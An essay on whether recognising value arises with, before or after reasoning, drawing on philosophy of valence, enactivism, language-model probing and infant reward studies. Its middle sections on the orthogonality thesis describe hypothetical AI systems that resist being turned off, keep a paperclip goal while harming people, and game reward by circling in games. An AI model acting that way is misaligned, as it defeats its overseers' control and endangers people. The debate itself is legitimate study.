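# Does the recognition of value emerge with other cognitive capacities or after them? Evidence from brains and artificial networks

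## What counts as recognising value, and how could its start be dated?

Value recognition is the capacity to register things as good or bad, better or worse. Humans have it, many animals have some form of it, and researchers now look for it in artificial neural networks. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether it arises together with reasoning, earlier, or only after other abilities have developed. The evidence comes from infants, people with brain damage, animals and programs that learn by reward, and language models at successive stages of training.

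"Recognising value" covers at least four abilities, so no single date can mark its start. A newborn who grimaces at a bitter taste and a juror who explains a verdict both register something as bad, but years of development separate them.

### Four kinds of value recognition

A *reward response* is an unlearned reaction to something as pleasant or unpleasant that inclines a creature to approach or avoid it. For example, a baby's face relaxes when it tastes sugar water. Such a response needs little of the brain. According to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*, facial reactions to sweetness occur even in anencephalic infants, who are born without most of the forebrain, and in rats after experimenters disconnect the forebrain.

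*Learned value* is an internal estimate, built from experience, of how much good or bad a situation or act will bring. In *On Valence*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers (2023) describes someone who eats a chicken salad, wakes up vomiting, and cannot bear the thought of chicken for weeks. Chicken became bad to this person by association with the nausea, which was bad without any learning.

*Third-party evaluation* means preferring or avoiding an agent because of how it treated someone else. For example, a child sees one playmate knock over another's tower and goes to play with somebody kinder. This differs from learned value because the child has lost nothing itself. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since the child may simply expect the playmate to knock over its tower too.

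An *explicit evaluative judgement* is a judgement that something is good, bad, right or wrong, which whoever makes it can state and support with reasons. For example, a customer might say that a shop should return an overpayment because the money never belonged to the shop.

The "other cognitive capacities" in the dispute are perception, memory, prediction, the understanding of other minds, and reasoning. Part of the ordering follows from the definitions alone. Learned value requires some memory and some prediction, and backing a judgement with reasons requires reasoning. Open questions include whether third-party evaluation requires a grasp of what other agents intend, and whether a capable reasoner must end up with any sense of value at all. Even the simplest kind of value recognition may have no single starting point, since *Nucleus Accumbens and Ventral Tegmental Area Functional Connectivity*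 describes a developmental model that divides reward processing into components that emerge at different times.

### Valence as representation and as command

Valence is the positive or negative character of a state or representation, such as the awfulness of a backache or the pleasantness of a drink when one is thirsty. Carruthers describes three roles for it. First, people imagine their options and tend to choose the one with the highest overall valence. Second, when an outcome is better or worse than expected, the mismatch (a reward prediction error) raises or lowers the value they attach to outcomes of that sort. Third, valence draws attention, sometimes to things the person was not yet conscious of.

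Researchers disagree about what valence is, and the answer affects how its start is dated. On Carruthers's theory, evaluativism, valence represents a thing's adaptive value, roughly how far things of its kind have helped or harmed survival and reproduction. This representation is nonconceptual. Carruthers argues that an animal can have an impression of better or worse without a concept of goodness, just as it can see that one heap holds more berries than another without a concept of number.

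The rival theory, imperativism, treats valence as a command. *The informational profile of valence* (Martínez and Barlassina, 2026) introduces the contrast with three sentences. "The door is closed" is a description, and is true or false. "The door is beautiful" is also true or false, but it is an evaluation, and evaluativists think valence is like this. "Close the door!" can only be obeyed or disobeyed, and imperativists think valence is like a command of this kind. On their view, a pleasant taste has the content "more of this!" and a bad smell has the content "less of this!". Imperativists disagree about whether "this" refers to the apple, for example, or to the experience of eating it. In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward defend the second version.

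Carruthers's main argument is that valence carries information about what is good or bad for the organism, and that choosing by valence tends to serve the organism well only because it carries this information. On the leading theories of mental representation, he argues, this is enough for valence to represent value, and adding a command would explain nothing further. He also notes that neuroscientists find valence signals in the orbitofrontal cortex, just behind the eyes, and in deeper structures linked to it, whereas a command to act should be nearer the regions that plan action. His other evidence is that people stare at gruesome accidents, though a command of "less of this!" ought to make them look away.

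Martínez and Barlassina reply with a test. A state describes the world if it carries more information about the world than about coming behaviour, and it commands if it carries more about behaviour. They apply this test to a 1976 experiment in which Mower asked people to rate how pleasant various temperatures felt. Overheated people found coolness pleasant and chilled people found it unpleasant, so one can infer little about the temperature from the rating alone, but a good deal about what the person will do next. An evaluativist can answer that pleasantness tracks whether the temperature is good for a body in that condition. Martínez and Barlassina object that this property combines two unrelated situations, warmth for a cold body and coolness for a hot one. Their objection seems weak, because both situations move the body back towards its normal temperature, which is a single property and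 important for survival. Their answer about the brain is better. The command "Less of this!" specifies no movement and no plan, so it need not be located in the brain regions responsible for either. A marathon runner in pain, for example, can feel the command's full force and still intend to finish.

The matter remains open, and the answer affects when the representation of value began. Carruthers counts snails among the animals capable of evaluative learning, so on his theory a snail that learns to avoid something already represents it as bad, and the representation of value is very old. If imperativism is right, the same snail may have only a command to avoid the thing, and representing value would begin with some later ability.

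### Representing value, being moved by it, feeling it

Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, imagines a patient, numb with anaesthetic, who sees in a mirror that the dentist has wrecked his mouth. Barlassina holds that the sight itself represents the damage as bad but feels neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Carruthers answers that the patient recognises the damage only conceptually, and that no evaluativist would confuse this with valence. On both accounts, the patient registers something bad and, for the moment, does not mind it.

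Being motivated by value is also separable from enjoying it. As *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* explains, the psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson split reward into wanting (the motivational pull of a thing), liking (the pleasure it gives) and learning. The standard example is addiction, in which wanting stays extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure, as *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures* describes. *Reward as a facet of word meaning* cites lesion experiments in animals suggesting that brain damage can abolish either wanting or liking without abolishing the other. Rolls's theory, presented in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, ties the two more closely together. It holds that a single specification of a goal produces both the work to obtain it and the pleasure on obtaining it, which is efficient for evolution.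 Even so, wanting and liking could share an origin and separate later.

*Reconceptualizing anhedonia* distinguishes core "liking" reactions, which may occur without awareness, from the pleasure a person consciously feels. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, likewise counts the gut's signals to the brain about sugar and fat as unconscious pleasure. So an anencephalic infant's facial expression on tasting something sweet is good evidence of a reward response, but poor evidence that the infant consciously feels pleasure.

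The distinction between representing value, acting on it and feeling it matters even more for artificial systems. A network might represent value through a pattern of activity that differs reliably between cruel and kind acts, yet have no feeling about them and produce the same output as it would without the pattern. Researchers can test for the pattern by examining the network's activity, and for its influence by observing or altering the network's choices. Neither test settles whether the network feels anything.

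### The possible orders

Any one kind of value recognition could emerge before, with, or after any other given capacity. There are two explanations for why they might emerge together. The constitutive claim is that evaluation is part of what cognition is, so neither can exist without the other. A weaker view is that the two only share a cause, such as the general growth of the brain, and so appear at about the same time. The predictions of these two views differ most on whether one should ever appear without the other.

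| Order | Value recognition without the other capacity | The other capacity without value recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Value first | Common early on | Absent early on; possible later, through damage |
| Together, each being part of the other | Never | Never |
| Together, through a shared cause | Absent in ordinary growth; possible through damage | Absent in ordinary growth; possible through damage |
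| Value after | Absent early on; possible later, through damage | Common early on |

The constitutive claim is the easiest to refute, since one clear case of reasoning without recognising value, or the reverse, would be enough. The convergence claim is that a system which reasons better will for that reason come to recognise what is valuable. If this is true, then among otherwise similar systems, better reasoners should recognise value better. A system could still go through a stage of reasoning without recognising value, provided that the stage ends as its reasoning improves further.

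Damage gives direct evidence of which capacities depend on others now, but only indirect evidence of which came first. If an adult loses the ability to read other people's intentions and still makes sound moral judgements, those judgements no longer depend on that ability. But the adult may have needed it in childhood to develop moral judgement.

### Looking inside a language model during training

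Researchers can save complete copies of a language model at many points in its development, which they cannot do with an infant. A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. In *pretraining*, the first phase, a program runs the network on text, and the network assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly a token, which may be a piece of a word). If the network gave the actual next word probability *p*, the error is −log *p*, which is small when *p* is close to 1. The program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions or trillions of words. In *post-training*, the later phases, developers shape how the model answers and acts, typically with sample answers and rewards for preferred ones.

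Value recognition should be dated separately in pretraining and post-training. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found moral distinctions in the internal activity of seven models that had only been pretrained, and found that post-training then selectively changed those distinctions. Dating value recognition from a model's first refusal would miss the distinctions formed in pretraining.

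A *checkpoint* is a copy of a network saved at one moment of training. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used 37 checkpoints from the early training of OLMo-2 1B, an openly released model with about a billion weights. The checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart.

Researchers often examine a checkpoint with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity. When the network processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its own weight, adds the results to a constant, *b*, and labels the sentence "moral" if the total, *w·h* + *b*, is above zero or "neutral" if it is below. Researchers choose the weights, *w*, and the constant to fit labelled examples, such as "She betrayed the woman" (moral) and "She greeted the woman" (neutral), without changing the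 network. They then test the probe on sentences not used to fit it, where guessing would be right half the time.

A high probe score means that the distinction can be read from the network in a simple way, not that the network uses it. The distinction may not be a moral one either, since the probe may have picked up on loaded words such as "betrayed". Small test sets add to the uncertainty. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) points out that the 95% confidence interval around a perfect score on 16 examples extends down to about 79%.

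### Why an onset can mislead

The *onset* of an ability is the first age or training step at which a measure of it passes a stated threshold. Reblitz-Richardson took as the onset the first checkpoint at which probe accuracy, averaged over the model's 16 layers, reached 70%. Dating an onset requires a rule like this, but the rule can make abilities that emerge together appear to emerge one after the other.

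Suppose a network learns to tell kind acts from cruel ones and to draw two-step inferences. Both abilities start at 0 and grow by 10 points per thousand training steps. Each point of ability adds one percentage point to a chance score of 50% on the kindness test, but only half a percentage point on the inference test, which is harder.

| Training steps | Ability (both) | Score on kindness | Score on inference |
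|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 60% | 55% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 70% | 60% |
| 3,000 | 30 | 80% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 40 | 90% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100% | 75% |

With a threshold of 70%, kindness has its onset at step 2,000 and inference at step 4,000, so value seems to come first. Lowering the threshold for inference alone to 60% makes the two onsets coincide, and lowering it to 55% puts inference first. The spacing of the measurements also affects the apparent order. A researcher with checkpoints only at steps 0 and 5,000 would find both abilities at step 5,000, even with the threshold at 70% for both, and might report that they emerge together. Infant studies that test babies at widely spaced ages run the same risk.

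The same problem arises with real measurements. Reblitz-Richardson compared four probe tests, two of them moral, and found that the better a classifier could do on a test from individual words alone, the earlier the test's onset. He concludes that timing by itself cannot separate a grasp of moral meaning from the ease of the test.

Thresholds can also make gradual growth look sudden. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and only fully correct answers count. If each digit has a 50% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole answer is right about 3% of the time. At 90% per digit, that rises to about 59%, so much of the steady progress per digit appears as a late jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a dispute over this effect, in which Wei and colleagues reported in 2022 that some abilities appear abruptly as models grow, and Schaeffer and colleagues argued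 in 2023 that the abruptness may come from the choice of measure. That explanation does not cover every case, because *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) tracked a continuous quantity, the probability of the correct token, and still found that capabilities rose sharply during training.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends using continuous scores where possible, accounting for task difficulty, and varying the prompts before claiming that an ability has emerged. To claim that one ability emerged before another, researchers also need comparable tests, and it is far from obvious how to make a test of kindness exactly as hard as a test of inference. Finding one ability where the other is missing altogether partly avoids this problem, although "missing" still means a score near chance on a particular test.

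## Why think that valuing and reasoning arise together?

Different arguments support the constitutive claim and the convergence claim. On a third, intermediate view, valuing and reasoning can occur separately but normally develop from the same learning. A finding that refutes one of these views may not refute the others.

### Sense-making

The most detailed defence of the constitutive claim comes from enactivism, an approach in cognitive science that treats cognition as something a living body does in its surroundings. According to *Making sense of sense making* (2012), enactivists hold that cognition rests on the activity of beings that generate and sustain themselves, and in doing so create their own domains of meaning and value. They call this activity *sense-making*.

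The idea grew out of biology. In the early 1970s Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, working in Santiago, proposed that the minimal organisation of a living thing is self-production, or *autopoiesis*. A cell's metabolism produces the membrane around it, and the membrane holds together the chemistry that metabolism needs. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) joined this biology to the philosophy of Hans Jonas, who had pointed out that an organism remains the same organism only by continually replacing its matter. A cell that stops exchanging matter with its surroundings dies.

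1. An organism exists only as long as it keeps producing itself, and it can fail.
2. So some conditions help it to continue and others threaten it.
3. What it meets therefore has a positive or negative value for it, as something to approach or to escape.
4. Cognition is the organism's way of dealing with its surroundings in the light of that value.
5. So cognition is evaluative from the start.

The standard example is a bacterium in sugar water. Sucrose becomes food only when a bacterium swims towards the higher concentration and its metabolism uses the molecules to keep the cell going. Weber and Varela distinguish an organism's environment, the physical impacts on it, from its world, which is the environment as evaluated from the standpoint of staying alive. They conclude that "contact with the world is thus always value."

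Ezequiel Di Paolo argued in 2005 that self-production alone can't account for degrees of value. As Colombetti explains in *Enaction, sense-making and emotion* (2010), it gives an organism only one concern, which is not to fall apart. Sugar would be good, its absence would be bad, and there would be nothing in between. For one concentration of sugar to be good, another better and a third not enough, the organism must also monitor its own condition and adjust it in relation to the limits within which it can live. Di Paolo calls this *adaptivity*. Thompson (2011) accepts the correction and makes adaptivity a condition of being recognisably alive.

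Colombetti goes further and counts sense-making as both cognition and emotion, because through it an organism interprets its surroundings and is moved to act. She concludes that there is "no room for emotionless cognition". By emotion she means the body's regulation of itself according to its needs, so a bacterium can have emotion without feeling fear.

Colombetti uses evidence from humans to argue against psychologists who separate appraisal (judging what an event means) from bodily arousal. Schachter and Singer proposed in 1962 that arousal is much the same in every emotion, and that a person's interpretation turns it into anger or joy. Colombetti cites later experiments in which people found unexplained arousal unpleasant rather than neutral. She also cites Antonio Damasio's report of a woman who began to sob and feel sad when an electrode stimulated part of her brainstem. The sadness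 ended when the stimulation did, and the woman could not say why she had felt so awful. These cases are good evidence that the body can produce negative valence without a judgement. They are much weaker evidence that no judgement occurs without emotion, which the constitutive claim requires.

### Does mattering for survival amount to recognising value?

An organism can fail to register something that matters to it, and it can respond to something as good that does not benefit it. Carbon monoxide has no colour or smell, so a person asleep in a room filling with it is in mortal danger and notices nothing. Conversely, if a chemical triggers a bacterium's swimming but the cell cannot digest it, the bacterium will follow the chemical to its source and gain nothing.

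An enactivist can answer by appealing to adaptivity. On Thompson's account, an organism regulates itself in relation to conditions it registers as improving or deteriorating, and the sleeper cannot register the carbon monoxide. This answers the objection, but registering a condition as improving is already a simple form of value recognition. The argument therefore assumes the ability it was supposed to derive from the need to stay alive.

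The argument supports only a modest conclusion. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has a reward response, but if the imperativists are right about valence, it may not represent anything as good. Barrett objects that "value" is highly ambiguous in Weber and Varela's paper, and that the later work on adaptivity and agency has not removed the ambiguity. *Living systems* raises a more basic doubt about whether words such as "purpose" and "valuation" suit organisms any better than they suit the rest of nature. Colombetti notes that Maturana and Varela themselves had explicitly excluded purposes from autopoiesis in 1980.

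People also value things that do nothing for their survival, and some die for them. Di Paolo argues that complex organisms develop new "forms of life" with values of their own, which metabolism makes possible but does not determine. Colombetti uses this idea to explain conflicts within one person. A man leaps away from a spider that he judges harmless, and a woman lights a cigarette that she judges bad for her, because each makes several evaluations at once. This description seems right, but if values can be independent of survival, the need to survive no longer explains them. Colombetti says she cannot yet explain how to get from an organism's sense-making to human evaluations and social values, which leaves both third-party evaluation and explicit evaluative judgement unexplained.

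If bacteria, which do not reason, nevertheless recognise value, then value recognition arises together with cognition in a very broad sense, and long before reasoning. Enactivists seldom stress this consequence of their view. They might add that reasoning inherits its evaluative character from these simpler forms, and Weber and Varela do write that the organism's scale of value prefigures the qualities its world will later take on. But inheritance ties reasoning to valuing only weakly, because descendants can lose their ancestors' traits, as whales lost their hind legs.

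### Systems that do not maintain themselves

A language model does not build or repair its own hardware, and it has no metabolism to maintain. According to the enactive argument, nothing matters to it, and if cognition is sense-making, it has no cognition either. An enactivist can therefore deny that its high scores on reasoning tests come from cognition. This protects the constitutive claim from the evidence, but only by making it a claim about how to use the word "cognition". Anyone who accepts the scores as evidence of reasoning has a counterexample in a system that reasons with nothing at stake for itself.

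A system whose own survival is not at stake might still represent what is good or bad for others. A vet can recognise that a dog is in pain when her own survival is not in question. The enactivist will reply that the vet is a living creature who draws on her own pains to understand the dog's. That may be true of vets, but it is disputed whether every possible system would need such experience. A network that reliably distinguished cruel acts from kind ones would be some evidence that not every system does.

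A robot that drives to its charger when its battery runs low is a harder case. It monitors and regulates its own condition, so it has something like adaptivity, but it does not produce its own parts. Weber and Varela report that Jonas thought an organism could not be adequately described in terms of regulation alone. On that view, the robot's battery does not matter to the robot. It is hard to see what observation could settle this, because the robot would behave the same way whether or not its battery mattered to it.

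### Rationality as the right response to value

Another route to the constitutive claim begins with reasons rather than life.

1. To be rational is to respond appropriately to reasons.
2. The fact that an act would cause pain is a reason against doing it, much as a wet street is a reason to believe that it has rained.
3. So a being that cannot respond to the goodness or badness of anything is not fully rational.

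A related idea in theories of moral responsibility is that people are responsible for an act only if they were responsive to the reasons for and against it, including moral reasons. *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) describes this condition as standard. It also mentions that Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and stronger motivation to act on it, and that Hume denied this.

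The main rival is the conception of rationality in decision theory. A rational agent gives every possible outcome *o* a number, its utility *u(o)*, and chooses the act *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p(o | a)* · *u(o)*

Here *p(o | a)* is the probability of the outcome if the agent does *a*, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Suppose an agent that wants only paperclips has two plans. The first gives a 90% chance of 100 paperclips and otherwise none, so its expected utility is 90. The second gives a 50% chance of 300 and otherwise none, so its expected utility is 150, and the agent chooses it. A doctor choosing between two plans to save lives could use the same arithmetic, and the formula gives no reason to prefer the doctor's utilities to the paperclip agent's.

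Defenders of the constitutive claim are right that choosing rationally requires some evaluation, since even the paperclip agent could not choose without ranking outcomes as better or worse. But its ranking may take no account of pain, and a system that only predicts the weather or proves theorems need not rank outcomes at all. Such a system does have to tell strong evidence from weak, which is a kind of evaluation, but an engineer can be an excellent judge of whether a bridge will hold without caring who is on it. Followers of Kant and Hume still disagree about whether that engineer is irrational or only callous.

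### Railton's shared-learning argument

The philosopher Peter Railton makes a claim about development rather than definition. In "Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial" (2020), as Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Railton suggests that moral learning and other learning depend on each other. His argument can be set out like this:

1. Responding appropriately to evidence and responding appropriately to what is ethically relevant may have a common root, so that neither develops fully without the other.
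2. High general intelligence requires the full development of the response to evidence.
3. So a system with high general intelligence would, by default, also respond to what is ethically relevant.

A child learning what makes a tower fall and what makes a playmate cry illustrates the common root. In both cases, the child has to notice which features of the situation make the difference and revise expectations that turn out wrong. Railton infers that in a highly intelligent artificial system, ethical sensitivity might be "not easily removed without serious impairment of other aspects of general intelligence". His claim is conditional. Dung reads him as arguing that a superintelligence is unlikely to lack morality, and Railton does not deny that somebody could build one that does.

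His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths, who have little empathy or remorse. If general and moral competence have a common root, damage to one should accompany damage to the other. But a correlation in adults could have several causes. For example, the same disturbance of brain development might impair both attention and empathy, even if neither depends on the other.

Dung mentions psychopaths as possible real-life *amoralists*, people who understand morality very well but are unmoved by it. Psychopaths fit this description only if their understanding is largely intact, but they can support Railton only if it is impaired. So the argument depends on what psychopaths fail to understand, and on whether they fail for the same reason that they do badly at other tasks.

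In a summary of his article for general readers, Dung gives a more informal argument for the link, borrowed from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Very few great scientists supported the Nazis, Werner Heisenberg being perhaps the most striking exception, and most of the outstanding researchers in Germany and Austria left. Perhaps their intelligence helped them see what was wrong. But the Nazi government began dismissing Jewish professors in 1933, and people don't need unusual intelligence to oppose a regime that persecutes them. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* offers a list as evidence against the link, which includes the humanitarian Darwin, the vindictive Newton, and two Nazis, the mathematician Oswald Teichmüller and the physicist Philipp Lenard. Neither list is a fair sample, and because both consist almost entirely of brilliant people, neither can show whether brilliant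 people are morally better than everybody else.

### Would a better reasoner revise its goals?

The convergence claim is about where improvement in reasoning leads, whatever the starting point. Müller and Cannon supply its most familiar argument:

1. A superintelligence would far exceed humans in virtually every kind of thinking.
2. Humans can reflect on their goals, judge them unreasonable or wrong, and change them.
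3. So a superintelligence could do this too.
4. It would take a substantial further argument to show that it would not do so, or would not act on the result.

They criticize how others use the *orthogonality thesis*, which Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. According to this thesis, how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goals can be. A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, unlike an instrumental goal, which it pursues as a means. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

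Müller and Cannon accept the thesis for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They deny it for human-like *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win. Similarly, a foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while a general may see that losing this battle is the way to win the war.

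Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who warn of dangerous AI suppose that such a system could work out that it cannot win if somebody turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it could not also work out that some things are more important than winning at Go. Supposing that the system could reach the first two conclusions but not the third seems arbitrary to them.

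Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that "accessible" has two meanings. A system may be able to *consider* whether a statement is true, or it may also be able to *conclude* that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything humans can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because the statement is false. Häggström argues that for a system that cares only about Go, "better" means "leads to more wins", and in that sense "Keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal" is false.

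This argument is ingenious but unconvincing, because it lets the system's goal determine what "better" means. A system that had learned the word from human speakers could understand the sentence as they do, just as an atheist can know what a church counts as a sin. Häggström himself allows something close to this. He grants that the system could work out that killing everyone breaks more of the Ten Commandments, or that it lowers the balance of pleasure over suffering. The system would recognise these facts but carry on with its plan because it cares about neither.

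### Dung's reply: understanding without motivation

Dung bases his reply to Railton, and to Müller and Cannon, on this distinction. He calls their objection the entanglement of intelligence and moral cognition, and he answers it in five steps.

1. The orthogonality thesis makes intelligence independent of *final goals*. It does not make intelligence independent of moral reasoning.
2. So a superintelligence might be better than anyone at answering "What ought I to do?" and at writing ethics papers.
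3. Something can motivate an agent only if it contributes to a goal that the agent already has.
4. If its only final goal is paperclips, then replacing that goal with a moral one would, in almost all circumstances, lead to fewer paperclips.
5. So it would normally keep its goal, however well it understood morality and however able it was to reconsider.

In his summary, Dung compares this to a footballer who wants his team to win. Judged by that wish, losing it would be bad, because he might then join the other side. Häggström describes the same mechanism but adds an exception. Suppose a more powerful system threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The maximiser would change its final goal, but for the sake of paperclips and not because it had seen that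 ecosystems are worth more.

The argument depends mostly on its third step, which resembles Hume's view that a belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. A Kantian would reject this step. Dung concludes only that, if it is true, neither Railton nor Müller and Cannon have given a reason to expect a superintelligence to behave morally.

People do seem to change their final goals, and Dung considers this objection. One of his answers is that humans' final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. But such drives don't seem to govern people's lives. A hunger striker, for example, still feels hunger but no longer acts on it. Dung's better answer is that humans and AI systems are very different, and the goals of many AI systems may come from a process that has nothing to do with their reasoning.

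He has in mind reinforcement learning, in which designers specify a reward and a program trains the system to collect as much of it as possible. Designers can train a system to excel at almost any reward, including a foolish one. Some systems trained on video games have piled up reward by moving endlessly in circles instead of playing. So in these systems skill is largely independent of whether the goal makes sense.

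But games are a narrow test, and Dung leaves open whether the abilities needed for a wide range of real tasks can also be trained with almost any reward. Nobody has shown that they can. If they cannot, competence would limit which goals a system can have, and something like Railton's hypothesis could still be true. Dung also doubts that the argument extends to systems trained in other ways, since their final goals are harder to identify.

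### Possible minds and likely minds

Armstrong defends a restricted orthogonality thesis. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals too complicated for the agent to use. For all other goals, he first points to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward it is given. No computer could run AIXI, so it shows only that such agents are possible in theory.

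For agents that somebody might really build, his argument starts with an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions. If engineers could build one, they could connect it to a system of merely human ability with any goal they liked. That system would query the Oracle about each available action and choose the one that best served its goal. Together, the two would be a superintelligence with that goal. So anyone who denies the thesis must explain why no such Oracle is possible, even though every superintelligence has to predict the consequences of its own actions.

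This is a strong argument against the view that all highly intelligent systems must come to have the same *goals*, but it doesn't count against the view that they would all come to *recognise* value. A good enough Oracle could presumably say which of two actions people would find cruel, and why. The Oracle would then recognise value without influencing the choices of the other half of the pair.

Showing that a mind is possible also does not show that it is likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers who argue that orthogonality is theoretically possible and then treat this as evidence that hostile AI is probable. Railton's hypothesis is about what happens by default, so it could be true even if everything in Armstrong's paper is correct. Armstrong says that for AI designers the thesis is mainly a warning not to rely on intelligence to produce good goals.

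### The moral realist's version

A moral realist can try to close the gap between recognising and caring:

1. There are objective moral truths. (This is *moral realism*.)
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. (This is *internalism*.)
4. So a sufficiently intelligent agent will be motivated to act morally.

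Häggström calls the combination of these premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts that it holds but does not rule it out. He admits that when he argues that a paperclip maximiser would keep its goal, he assumes that such stable goals are possible. If the Tall Order is true, they are not, so his argument is partly circular.

Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of philosophers who specialise in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. So at most 41% favoured both, and probably fewer did, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

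Dung's main objection is that internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about how anyone will behave. Internalists can accept that a system might say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips without hesitation. They can say that the system only used the words and did not make a sincere moral judgement, though Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

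His objection makes it harder to say when value recognition emerges. If internalism is true, a system that moral considerations cannot motivate has never made a genuine moral judgement, however good its answers are. Researchers can avoid the dispute by reporting separately whether a system gives correct, well-supported answers and whether those answers affect what it does.

Even if the Tall Order holds, a superintelligence might not agree with humans. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the true morality requires maximizing pleasure. A system that discovered this would have moral reasons to convert all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. If we scored this system by its agreement with human moral opinion, it would lose points even though its moral view was correct.

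Häggström, crediting Armstrong, suggests picturing an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of all possible goals. The path can end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, and in only one place if the Tall Order is true. An intermediate possibility is that it might end in one of several places, depending on where it began.

### What would count as evidence

| Claim | Would count for it | Would count against it |
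|---|---|---|
| Cognition is sense-making | Systems with nothing at stake for themselves never get beyond imitating reasoning | Such a system reasons well on problems unlike any it has met |
| Rationality includes responding to value | Agents blind to harm also fail at reasoning that has nothing to do with harm | Agents blind to harm reason and plan as well as others |
| Moral and general learning share a root | Removing moral distinctions from a system damages its general reasoning | The system loses the distinctions and reasons as well as before |
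| Better reasoners recognise value | Among otherwise similar systems, moral judgement improves as reasoning does | Reasoning improves a great deal and moral judgement stays poor |
| Better reasoners are moved by value | Systems with a harmful goal give it up as their reasoning improves | They keep the goal and pursue it more effectively |

Some patients reason well but choose badly after brain damage. Their cases are relevant mostly to the last of these claims, because people can choose badly for many reasons other than failing to recognise value.

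The fourth claim, convergence, is that better reasoning itself produces better moral judgement. Comparing smaller and larger language models is an easy but poor test of this. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of praise, blame and advice. A larger model trained on more of it will probably improve at both reasoning and moral judgement, but the extra text could explain both improvements. A fairer test would be to improve a model's reasoning with material that has no moral content, such as mathematics, and then measure whether its moral judgement also improved.

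Railton's hypothesis can be tested more directly, because he predicts what removing ethical sensitivity should do. Researchers could suppress the activity that separates cruel acts from kind ones in a network, then test the network's reasoning on unrelated problems. Because suppressing almost anything in a network may do some harm, they would also need to suppress an equally prominent distinction with no moral content, such as past versus present tense. If that did as much damage, the result would not be evidence of a specific link between ethical sensitivity and reasoning.

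## How early do reward and preference work in infants?

Babies show a reward response within hours of birth. In 1988 Diana Rosenstein and Harriet Oster put sweet, salty, sour and bitter solutions on the tongues of 12 babies about two hours old and filmed their faces. The babies relaxed and sucked after tasting sugar, pursed their lips at sour citric acid, and gaped at bitter quinine. Salt produced no distinctive expression. Babies of that age have had very little chance to learn which tastes are good for them.

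A facial expression could be a reflex, and infants born without most of the forebrain react to sweetness too. But newborns also learn from sugar. In 1984 Elliott Blass and colleagues stroked the foreheads of babies between two and 48 hours old and gave them sugar water straight after each stroke. Soon the babies turned their heads and sucked in response to the stroke itself. When the sugar stopped coming, most cried, but few babies did if the stroke had never predicted sugar. The crying suggests that they had expected something and missed it.

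So infants can begin to learn value in their first two days of life, at least for a touch that comes just before a taste. *The Developmental Origins of Opioid Use Disorder and Its Comorbidities* dates both the response to sugar and learning about such rewards less precisely, to the first months of life in humans and the first days in rodents. The experiments with newborns show that humans start at the early end of that range.

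Newborns also have preferences that don't involve food. In 1980 Anthony DeCasper and William Fifer gave ten babies, all under three days old, a dummy connected to a tape recorder. The length of a baby's pauses between bursts of sucking determined whether the tape played the baby's mother or another woman reading the same story. Eight of the ten shifted their pauses toward the length that played their mother's voice.

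### The kicking-and-mobile task

The best-known test of early reward learning needs only a cot, a ribbon and a mobile. Carolyn Rovee-Collier developed it in the late 1960s, and it works like this:

1. The baby lies under the mobile with a ribbon round one ankle. The ribbon is not yet attached to the mobile, and the experimenter counts kicks to get a baseline.
2. The experimenter ties the ribbon to the mobile, so that harder and faster kicking makes it swing more.
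3. After several minutes the experimenter unties the ribbon and counts again. A baby who has learned keeps kicking well above the baseline.
4. Days later the baby sees the mobile again, with the ribbon still untied. Kicking above the baseline now shows memory.

Suppose a baby kicks eight times a minute at first and 20 times a minute once the ribbon is attached. If she kicks 18 times a minute when she returns a week later, she has remembered, but if she is back to eight, she has forgotten or lost interest.

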